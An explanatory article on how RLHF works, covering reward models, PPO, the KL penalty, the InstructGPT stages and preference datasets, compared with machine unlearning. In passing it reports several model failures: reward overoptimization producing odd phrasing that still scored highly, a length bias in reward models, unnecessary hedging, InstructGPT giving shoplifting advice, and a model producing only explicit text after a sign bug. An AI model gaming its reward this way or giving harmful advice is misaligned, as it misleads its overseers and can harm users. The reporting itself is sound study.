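# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: how preference data shapes model answers, and how the method compares with unlearning

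## Background: model answers, human feedback and unlearning

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people prefer. People judge samples of the model's output. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments as a numerical score, and further training shifts the language model toward answers with high scores. In machine unlearning, a developer collects text or behavior that a finished model should not produce and trains the model not to produce it. Both methods can be used to stop a model from giving harmful answers, and some researchers argue that unlearning does this with much cheaper data.

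### How training changes the probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 50,257 of them in its vocabulary. For any stretch of text the model computes how likely each token is to come next, and multiplying these figures gives the probability of a whole answer. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, use this product to treat a language model as a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. With x for the prompt, y for an answer of n tokens and π for the policy:

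π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn, the answer's probability is their product, 0.01. For an answer of several hundred tokens, the product is tiny even if the answer is natural. In training, an answer's probability therefore matters relative to what it was before or to the probability of another answer.

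A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. In ordinary training it is the negative logarithm of the text's probability, so the three-token answer has a loss of −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and a text that the model predicts with certainty has a loss of 0. The gradient of the loss gives, for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, 175 billion in GPT-3), how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed. A gradient step moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

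θ ← θ − λ∇ℓ

Here θ stands for the parameters, ℓ for the loss and λ for the step size. The step makes the text in the example more likely. Changing the minus sign to a plus gives gradient ascent, which makes the same text less likely and is commonly used in unlearning.

A toy case shows where the probability goes. Suppose that after a request for an explanation only three tokens can follow: "People", which would begin an explanation, "Please", which would begin another request, and "#", which would begin gibberish. Suppose also that training acts directly on a score for each token, and that a token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its score. One step of size 1 then has these effects, in rounded percentages:

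| Next token | Before training | After an ordinary step on "People" | After a gradient ascent step on "Please" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "People" | 20 | 50 | 28 |
| "Please" | 70 | 39 | 59 |
| "#" | 10 | 10 | 13 |

The ordinary step raises the probability of the token that a person wants. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the unwanted token by 11 points but doesn't specify what should replace it. Both of the other tokens, including the gibberish, gain some of those points. The larger share goes to the token that was already more likely, which in this example is the good one. A real model uses the same parameters for every other prompt, so a step on one example can also change answers to unrelated questions.

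### Why predicting text is not enough

Pretraining, the long first phase of building a language model, applies ordinary training steps to a huge body of text from the internet and books. It produces a model that is good at continuing documents. But as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), predicting the next token on a webpage is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

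The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, gives an example from Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI. If a user types "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old", GPT-3 might well continue with "Please explain climate change to a six-year old" and then a similar line about the big bang. This is useless as an answer, though it is quite a reasonable prediction, since a page that contains one such line may be a list of them.

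An obvious remedy is to continue the same kind of training on good answers only. This helps, but *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) explains why it falls short. The loss measures how likely the human text was, without distinguishing an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym. It also pushes the model to give some probability to every human text in the set, including the poor ones. And when the model writes by itself, it can produce passages unlike those it trained on, where its predictions are worse. OpenAI's post about the same project, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, adds that a model that imitates people may make up facts when it is unsure. Developers need people's judgments to train a model directly for quality.

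### Three kinds of label and three senses of "positive example"

Leike's prompt can illustrate the main forms that such judgments take, with invented answers.

In a demonstration, a person writes or approves the answer that the model should imitate. A labeler might write, "A long time ago, some people rode a big rocket to the Moon. They walked around, picked up rocks and came home." Training then uses ordinary gradient steps to make the model more likely to produce this text.

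In a comparison, the model produces two or more answers and a human labeler picks the best one. Suppose answer A reads "Apollo 11 entered lunar orbit on July 19, 1969, and the lunar module separated the next day", and answer B reads "Astronauts flew to the Moon and hopped around. The Moon is as big as the Earth." A labeler judging the answers for a six-year-old may well choose B. The record then contains the prompt, B as the preferred answer and A as the rejected one.

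In a single rating, a person reacts to one answer without comparing it with another. A chatbot user who received answer B might press the thumbs-up button because the child laughed. The user would not have considered answer A or flagged B's false statement about the Moon's size.

Each of these labels can supply what researchers call a positive example, but the term means something different for each. A demonstration is positive in a strong sense, because someone vouches for its content, and it may be an answer that the model would almost never have produced by itself. A preferred answer is positive only relative to its rival, so it can win the comparison and still be wrong. The model usually wrote it, and it always comes with a negative example, the rejected answer. An answer with a thumbs-up also comes from the model, and the label records one user's satisfaction, which may have had little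 to do with accuracy.

### From video games to text

RLHF in its present form began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which aimed to train systems on goals that a person can recognize but may be unable to demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. Contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair. A reward model learned to predict these choices while reinforcement learning trained the robot to score well on that model. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. With 5,500 comparisons per game, systems trained this way also learned substantially on most of seven Atari games without access to the game's own reward.

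These experiments used no demonstrations. The earliest clips came from an untrained policy, so a preferred clip at that stage was just the better of two roughly random movements. A long series of such choices was enough to train a backflip. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recordings of human play as a separate source of feedback. The recordings were available from the start, and people supplied the comparisons during training.

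Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, which is one reason to collect comparisons instead of scores. Ziegler and colleagues, who applied the method to GPT-2 in 2019, first asked labelers to rate texts from 1 to 10. They abandoned this because two good labelers would use the scale differently, and labelers shifted their standards as the model's output changed. Many scores could also cluster around 7 and 8, which made careless labelers hard to catch. Comparisons avoid differences in how people use a scale, but they record only the order of preference, not its strength. Labelers also still disagree when comparing. When they chose the happiest of four continuations of a story, two of them agreed 38% of the time, against 25% for random picks. Thumbs-up ratings have the same problem as scores, because each user decides how good an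 answer must be to deserve one.

A few thousand comparisons were enough to train a model on simple matters of style. After 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 86% of cases. A bug in the same project showed that these data also contain a lot of information about bad answers. It reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, the term that normally keeps the model close to ordinary language. The output stayed fluent, but labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon produced only that kind of text, even when the opening was innocent.

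Summaries were harder. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 labels, and the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from its source. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts in the test. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. If so, their choices taught the model to copy.

Stiennon and colleagues responded in 2020 by supervising labelers more closely and collecting 64,832 comparisons of summaries. In 61% of cases, labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to those that Reddit users had written of their own posts. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the Reddit users' summaries, the figure was 43%. A summary written by a person is therefore not guaranteed to be good either. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues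 extended the method from summaries to instructions of all kinds with the InstructGPT models.

### Unlearning and the claim about its data

Unlearning in its older sense means removing the influence of particular training data. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes how research on it responded to data protection rules such as the "right to be forgotten". If someone withdraws consent for the use of their personal data, the ideal result is the model that would have existed without that data. Deleting the data and retraining from scratch is the exact method, but it is far too expensive for a large language model. Researchers therefore look for approximations, usually without a retrained model to check them against.

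In its newer sense, unlearning means suppressing a behavior or capability, whatever data it came from. Liu and colleagues consider removing the influence of data often crucial for protecting intellectual property, and removing capabilities more practical for safety. In one of their examples, a project on unlearning Harry Potter aimed to stop a model from producing content about the character, whether the model had learned it from the novels, blog posts or the news. Removing only the influence of the novels would leave the influence of the other sources.

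Unlearning is compared with RLHF mostly as a way to suppress behavior. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) start from a forget set, which pairs prompts with answers the model should not give. The pairs need not occur in the model's training data. They can represent a general concept such as harmfulness, in the hope that the effect will spread to similar prompts. Gradient ascent makes the unwanted answers less likely. Normal data, consisting of harmless prompts with ordinary responses from people or an AI, helps preserve the model's other abilities.

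Yao and colleagues claim that unlearning requires only negative examples, whereas RLHF requires positive ones, which they describe as helpful and often human-written. Negative examples can come from users who report bad answers or from red teaming, in which testers deliberately provoke a model, and much of this collection can be automated. Collecting positive examples, they say, often requires hiring people to write them. That description fits demonstrations much better than preferred answers or answers with a thumbs-up.

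Yao and colleagues, who also compared unlearning with RLHF in an experiment, recommend unlearning when developers have little money and computing power and their first priority is to stop harmful output. Because they assume that the developer has no examples of good replies to harmful prompts to train on, they count even an irrelevant or nonsensical reply as a success. They defend this standard by arguing that a single harmful answer can immediately destroy a user's trust, no matter how many good answers the model could have given afterward.

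## InstructGPT: the three training stages

In January 2022, OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a family of models made from GPT-3 with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Labelers first wrote demonstrations for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked answers to train a reward model on their preferences. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Earlier work on summaries had used the same outline, but InstructGPT applied it to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. This version became the standard form of RLHF. Lambert (2025) still organizes the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* around it, but describes RLHF as only one part of what developers now do to a model after pretraining. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

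### Labelers, prompts and answers

About 40 contractors produced the data and did most of the evaluation. OpenAI hired them through the freelancing site Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI, after a test in which candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI used 75% agreement with its researchers on the flagging and ranking as a rough cutoff.

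GPT-3's users rarely phrased their prompts as instructions, so labelers wrote the first ones themselves. OpenAI trained an early InstructGPT on demonstrations alone and put it on its Playground, a web page where customers could try models. Most of the later prompts came from there. OpenAI took at most about 200 from any one user and kept prompts with personal information out of the training data. Ouyang and colleagues give these counts of training prompts:

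| Stage | Prompts | Written by labelers | Sent by customers | What labelers added | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An answer to each prompt | Labelers |
| 2. Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers | Language models |
| 3. Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing | The model in training |

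People wrote answers only in stage 1. The models generated the answers in stages 2 and 3, and people ranked them only in stage 2.

The labelers wrote less than the figure of 12,725 suggests. Many of their prompts contained an instruction with a few solved examples, and the researchers made several training items from one instruction by choosing different examples each time. The answers were also short, with a median of 18 tokens for labeler-written prompts and 39 for customers' prompts. Multiplying the average lengths by the counts gives about 620,000 tokens for all demonstrations, including those held back for validation, which is the length of a handful of novels.

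### Stage 1: supervised training on demonstrations

In the first stage, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations with ordinary gradient steps. One prompt defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. The labeler wrote a sentence about running into Margaret and meeting Tom. GPT-3 without this training responded with three new definitions of serendipity, each followed by the same request for a sentence, much as in Leike's example about the moon landing.

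The demonstrations were the strongest positive examples in the procedure, but their quality was uneven. Ouyang and colleagues print five, chosen from a set of 15 to show a range of tasks. One has weekly jobless claims rising from 860,000, but the article in the prompt gives 866,000. Another is a shopping list that begins with the typo "ucchini". A third refers to the glottis, the vagus nerve and cortisol, although the prompt asked for an explanation suited to a five-year-old. Training the model to imitate the demonstrations makes flawed answers like these more likely, along with the good ones.

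The researchers trained the model on the demonstrations for 16 passes. Its loss on held-back demonstrations began rising after the first pass, which is usually a reason to stop training. But further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings, so the researchers continued and chose the final version by its reward score. The loss measures how closely a model predicts one labeler's exact wording, and a model can get worse at that while its answers improve.

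How closely the demonstrations resembled real use mattered more than how many there were. Ouyang and colleagues also trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0, which recast academic language tasks as instructions. On customers' prompts, both models did slightly worse than the one trained on some 13,000 demonstrations. The researchers point out that academic collections favor tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

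### Stage 2: a reward model learned from rankings

For the second stage, a labeler saw four to nine answers to the same prompt. Most came from models trained on demonstrations, and some came from models already trained with reinforcement learning. The labeler rated each answer from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as violent content or harmful advice, and then ranked them all. Labelers could tie answers that were about equally good, and the researchers later dropped the tied pairs.

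A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, before the removal of ties. These are far from independent, since one person's ranking of nine answers produced all 36. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted (it learned peculiarities of the training data) in a single pass. Keeping all the comparisons from a prompt together in one training step prevented the overfitting. It also saved computation, because the model processed each answer only once.

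The reward model was a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters, whose last layer produced a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. OpenAI used the same reward model for language models of all three sizes. A reward model with 175 billion parameters might have predicted preferences slightly better, but its training was less stable, and using it would have required much more compute in the third stage.

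To turn rankings into scores, the researchers used what statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The chance that a labeler prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ is the logistic function. It converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

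loss = −ln σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The researchers average this over all the pairs from a prompt. Some values show how it behaves:

| Preferred answer's score minus rejected answer's | Predicted chance of the labeler's choice | Loss | Strength of the push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

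The last column is the slope of the loss, which determines how hard a training step pushes the two scores apart. In the moon landing example, the labeler preferred the simple answer, with astronauts hopping around, to the technical one about lunar orbit. If the reward model scores the simple answer 1 and the technical answer 2, the gap is −1 and the loss is 1.31. The training step then pushes the simple answer's score up and the technical answer's score down equally hard. Once the gap reaches 3, the comparison barely changes the scores.

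The positive example here is a preferred answer, but it doesn't have to be a good one. If a labeler ranks four bad answers, the least bad wins three comparisons and training raises its score, even if it contains a false statement about the Moon's size. A score has no meaning by itself, because adding 100 to every score would leave the differences, and therefore the losses, unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the reward model's scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged 0. An answer with a score above 0 therefore scores higher than the average demonstration.

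To test how well reward models predicted preferences, the InstructGPT team split the labelers into five groups and trained models on data from four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. The labelers agreed with one another in 72.6% of cases, so there was little room to do better. In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised a reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1%.

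Reward models can also learn things labelers did not intend. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the improved version higher. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for human judges. When the improvement made the summary shorter, the figure fell to 62.6%, against 76.4% for people. The reward model had learned a bias toward longer summaries, and a policy trained against such a model can raise its score by writing more.

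### Stage 3: reinforcement learning with PPO

The third stage starts with two copies of the language model trained on the demonstrations. One stays frozen as the reference model, and the other, called the policy, continues training. The policy receives a random customer prompt and writes an answer, sampling each token from its own probabilities. The reward model scores the complete answer. The policy then receives a new prompt rather than a user's reaction or a follow-up question.

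The reward is the score minus the KL penalty. With π for the policy and π_ref for the reference model, the reward for answer y to prompt x is:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of the logarithm in the formula over the policy's own answers. OpenAI set β, the weight of the penalty, to 0.02. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens has a score of 2, and the policy makes each token about 1.65 times as likely as the reference model does. The logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, so the logarithm for the whole answer is about 50. The penalty is then 0.02 × 50 = 1, which reduces the reward to 1. If the two models had been equally likely to write the answer, there would have been no penalty and the reward would have been 2.

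A reward of 1 may be good or bad, depending on the prompt. PPO therefore uses another model, the value function, to predict how much reward the policy will get from any point in an answer. In InstructGPT this was a further 6-billion-parameter model that started as a copy of the reward model. The difference between the reward and the prediction is the advantage. In the basic form of this kind of learning, the update to the parameters follows:

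advantage × ∇ ln π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

The second factor is the ordinary training step that makes a text more likely. A positive advantage leaves the step's direction unchanged, so the policy imitates its own answer. If the advantage is negative, the step reverses and becomes gradient ascent on the loss, which unlearning commonly uses. Reinforcement learning thus turns the model's own answers into positive and negative examples, depending on how each reward compares with the value function's prediction. An answer with a reward of 1 is a positive example if the prediction was 0.5 and a negative one if it was 1.5. As the policy improves and predictions rise, training starts to discourage answers it once encouraged.

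Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added a limit on the size of each update. An algorithm would ideally take several training steps on the same batch of answers, because producing them is expensive, but with the basic rule this often changes the policy so much that it ruins it. PPO keeps track of the ratio ρ between a token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. With A for the advantage, it maximizes:

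min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) · A)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. If the advantage were negative, lowering the probability would improve the objective only down to 0.08. PPO uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped values because updates for other tokens can move this token's probability the wrong way. If the advantage is positive but the probability has dropped to 0.07, the clipped value would give no gradient to correct the drop. The unclipped value is lower, so PPO uses it, and its gradient raises the probability again.

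Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result on each task scored 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping set at 0.2. It fell to −0.39 without the limit, largely because one simulated robot did much worse than a random policy. Clipping is a soft limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that it removes the incentive to push the ratio out of its range, approximating a strict limit with much less computation.

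InstructGPT's policy wrote 256,000 answers in this stage, about eight for each prompt, in 500 batches of 512. A token whose probability rose by the full 20% in each of ten batches would become about six times as likely without clipping ever taking effect, because the ratio that clipping limits resets to 1 with every batch. Clipping slows the policy's changes, but only the KL penalty holds it near a fixed model.

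### What the KL penalty prevents

Without a penalty, the best possible policy is one that always gives the answer with the highest score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and show that it follows from the objective itself. Better exploration would not prevent it, and neither would a perfect reward model. With the penalty, the best policy becomes:

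π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer starts with its probability under the reference model and gains or loses according to its score. For a prompt with only three possible answers, and with β set to 1 to keep the numbers readable:

| Answer | Probability under the reference model | Score | Best policy with the penalty | Best policy without it |
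|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0 | 28% | 0% |
| Second | 30% | 1 | 38% | 0% |
| Third | 10% | 2 | 34% | 100% |

With the penalty, the third answer more than triples its probability and the other two remain possible. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's weight by e⁵⁰. The probabilities of whole answers can differ by as much, because each is a product of hundreds of factors, so a multiplier this large need not make the model collapse onto one answer.

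The formula also shows why the demonstrations still matter in the third stage. If the reference model gives an answer a probability near zero, only an enormous score could make that answer common. Preference training mostly changes how often the model gives answers it already had a realistic chance of producing. People can directly introduce other answers only through the demonstrations.

The reward model is least reliable on text unlike anything that people ranked, and a policy trained to maximize its scores tends to produce such text. A policy that collapses on one answer may therefore collapse on a bad one, which is a problem even for tasks such as translation, where Korbak and colleagues concede that a case can be made for caring only about the single best output. In Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, a policy that had moved too far from its reference model summarized a Reddit post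 by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics. The summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The policy's summaries of quite different posts, about a broken fridge or a roommate's rent, used the same odd phrases and often ended in "pls halp". They still conveyed roughly what the posts were about, and the reward model scored them highly. Later researchers measured this effect, called overoptimization, in detail.

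For InstructGPT, human ratings were best with a penalty strength (β) of around 0.01 to 0.02, and both no penalty and a penalty a hundred times stronger did poorly. How much the penalty itself contributes is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that in its experiments the penalty worked much like stopping the training early. At any given distance from the starting model, policies trained with and without the penalty scored equally well on a separate reward model that stood in for human judgment. The paper cautions that this result may depend heavily on the training settings, and that PPO's own limit on each update already slows the policy's drift. A developer who knew exactly when to stop might not need the penalty, but InstructGPT's developers trained for a set number of answers, and the penalty clearly helped them.

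### Mixing in pretraining text

The first models from this procedure had lost some of GPT-3's skill at standard tests, an effect that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Their remedy was to mix ordinary prediction of GPT-3's pretraining text into the third stage. The full objective, averaged over the policy's answers and over the pretraining text, was:

average of [r(x, y) − β ln (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))] + γ · average of [ln π(pretraining text)]

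The weight γ was 27.8, and the policy saw eight pretraining passages for every answer it wrote. The name InstructGPT normally refers to models trained in this way. These are the results for models with 175 billion parameters, with no solved examples in the prompt:

| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | RLHF without pretraining text | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choosing a sensible continuation (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
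| SQuAD 2.0: questions about a passage (overlap with the right answer, out of 100) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: questions that need reasoning over a passage (same measure) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (similarity to a human translation, out of 100) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Adding the pretraining text recovered most of the performance lost to reinforcement learning on SQuAD and translation, and on HellaSwag the model scored higher than GPT-3. It hardly helped on DROP, because most of that loss had come from training on the demonstrations. The gap on DROP shrank to about two points when the prompt included a few solved examples, so the model had not lost the skill. In tests on the smallest model, strengthening the KL penalty instead did not repair the losses, even when β was a hundred times its usual value, and a β that high reduced the reward considerably.

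Training also makes the pretraining passages more likely, though nobody chose them as good answers. They are included to preserve what the model could already do, like the normal data in Yao and colleagues' unlearning method.

### What the training achieved, and its cost in computing

Labelers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of instructions and good answers, which improve its performance.

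It also won 73% of comparisons with the 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations, which suggests that the rankings and reinforcement learning added a good deal beyond the demonstrations. Whether rankings are a better use of labelers' time remains unclear, because the demonstration-only model never received the extra demonstrations that the same people could have written instead of ranking. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their summarization project, where they could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations.

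InstructGPT's gains in truthfulness depend on the measure. In tasks such as summarizing, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They report in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. That figure is consistent with the automatic grading, which the test's creators told them overstated the gains. Human graders found small but statistically significant improvements, except that the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

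The researchers gave the models the openings of sentences, some of them offensive, and had a program rate the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. With an instruction to be respectful, the largest InstructGPT averaged 0.196 and GPT-3 0.233. Without any instruction they were nearly level, at 0.234 and 0.231. With an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT rose to 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3. The training had made the model better at following instructions about tone, whether they asked for respectful or offensive text. It did not significantly improve the model's results on two tests of social bias.

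All this took little computing compared with GPT-3's pretraining. The usual unit is the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day:

| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised training on demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text | 60 | 1.6% |

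Ouyang and colleagues give no separate figure for the reward model, which was about a thirtieth of the policy's size. Reinforcement learning took twelve times as much compute as imitation, because the policy must generate each answer before training on it, and the process also runs the reference model, the reward model and the value function. Adding the pretraining text also doubled the training time. For a developer with a pretrained model and a small budget, that factor of twelve would matter more than the comparison with pretraining. It is part of why researchers looked for ways to train on preference comparisons without a reward model.

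OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) argues that the procedure, which uses under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, can teach a model little that is new and mainly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 had but that users found hard to bring out with a prompt. Consistent with this, InstructGPT could often answer questions about computer code and follow instructions in French, although both were rare in its training data. When asked in Swedish for a story about a time-traveling frog, it followed the instruction but wrote mostly in English.

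### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of people, not to human values in general. Of the 19 labelers who answered an anonymous survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. More than 96% of the data was in English. OpenAI had only one labeler judge most comparisons, which saved money but left no record of where others would have disagreed.

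Labelers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did, so the model had learned more than the individual preferences of the original 40. But the new labelers came from the same two companies, so the test provides little evidence of what people in other circumstances would prefer.

The labelers' choices also reflected the instructions OpenAI's researchers wrote for them. The researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and asked labelers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. They suspect this request is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged unnecessarily. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that no one could accurately predict the result, then listed the factors involved. If the researchers are right, the preferred answers taught the model to sound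 cautious as well as to be careful about facts.

Customers also influenced the model, because their prompts determined which tasks it was trained on. They were an unusual group, since for most of the project OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist whose first names came from its own employees. A customer's interests may also differ from those of the people who use its product. Ouyang and colleagues mention a company that wants to maximize the time people spend on its platform.

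OpenAI told the contractors labeling the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed this order for the final evaluation, so labelers judged the finished model by a different standard from the one used in training. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, GPT-3 produced a list of other questions, such as how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave practical advice on shoplifting. A labeler following the training criteria would have ranked InstructGPT's answer first. A preferred answer can therefore be a positive example of the behavior that unlearning aims to remove, and whether RLHF makes a model refuse depends on what its labelers are told to prefer.

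## Two preference datasets: who labels, what they mark and what it costs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the chip maker NVIDIA have each released a large set of human comparisons of answers and described how they collected it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's dataset, which dates from the same year as InstructGPT. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's. Models wrote nearly all the answers in both datasets, so the positive examples are almost all preferred answers rather than demonstrations written by people.

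| | Anthropic (2022) | NVIDIA (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers | About 30 regular workers and a larger pool, mostly in the US | More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |
| Who wrote the prompts | The labelers | Users of ChatGPT |
| Who wrote the answers | Anthropic's own models | 17 models from six companies |
| Comparisons | About 162,000 | 40,476 |
| Labelers per comparison | Normally 1 | 3 to 5 |
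| Agreement | About 63%, between workers and researchers | Weighted kappa of 0.89, after filtering |
| Harmful requests | About 44,000 comparisons | Removed |

### Anthropic's conversations

Anthropic found its labelers on Upwork and on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers invited experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk, then reviewed the 20 or so who had produced about 80% of the data. They kept those who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, guessing that they would also judge answers well. With the people from Upwork, the project had about 30 regular labelers. Of the 28 who answered a survey, 71% had a college or graduate degree and 68% were white, which made them quite different from OpenAI's labelers.

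A worker typed a message to the model, saw two answers and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from that answer, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Workers also marked how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. The researchers threw out the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal.

Workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" meant. The instructions told them that lying isn't helpful and to distrust any web address the model gave, since the model had no internet access. Even so, they often preferred answers with addresses that did not work, so the positive examples in those comparisons included made-up sources.

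Anthropic skipped the demonstrations that OpenAI had begun with. It started from a 52-billion-parameter model that behaved much as if its prompt began with sample conversations with a good assistant. RLHF can therefore work without thousands of human-written answers, at least when the starting model already behaves like an assistant. Late in the project, however, workers from Upwork could edit an answer, and the researchers then stored the edited version as preferred and the original as rejected. This affected less than 10% of the last batch of data.

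The 118,000 helpfulness comparisons came in three batches. The starting model wrote the answers for the first 44,000. For the next 52,000, the model usually wrote 16 answers at a time and a reward model picked the best. Models trained with RLHF wrote the answers for the last 22,000, and the researchers replaced them with better ones about once a week.

To find out whether the better answers mattered, Bai and colleagues trained one policy on 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and another on about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Although the amount of data was nearly the same, workers clearly preferred the second policy. Comparisons between good answers evidently taught the model things that comparisons between mediocre ones did not. Good answers were also harder to compare, and the final reward model predicted the workers' choices 74% of the time in the first batch and 67% in the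 last.

When Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 of the comparisons, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time; random labeling would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this poor compared with OpenAI's projects, though they suspect that the sample was harder than average. They had not screened workers for label quality. Screening usually means giving everyone the same test items and comparing their labels with the researchers' own, but here every conversation was different. Workers who raised difficult subjects also tended to get lower agreement scores, so a filter based on agreement could have removed some of the most useful people.

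The noise did less damage than one might expect from the 63% figure. Anthropic's largest reward model learned from these labels, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. A model trained on many labels can average out some individual mistakes.

### Choosing the more harmful answer

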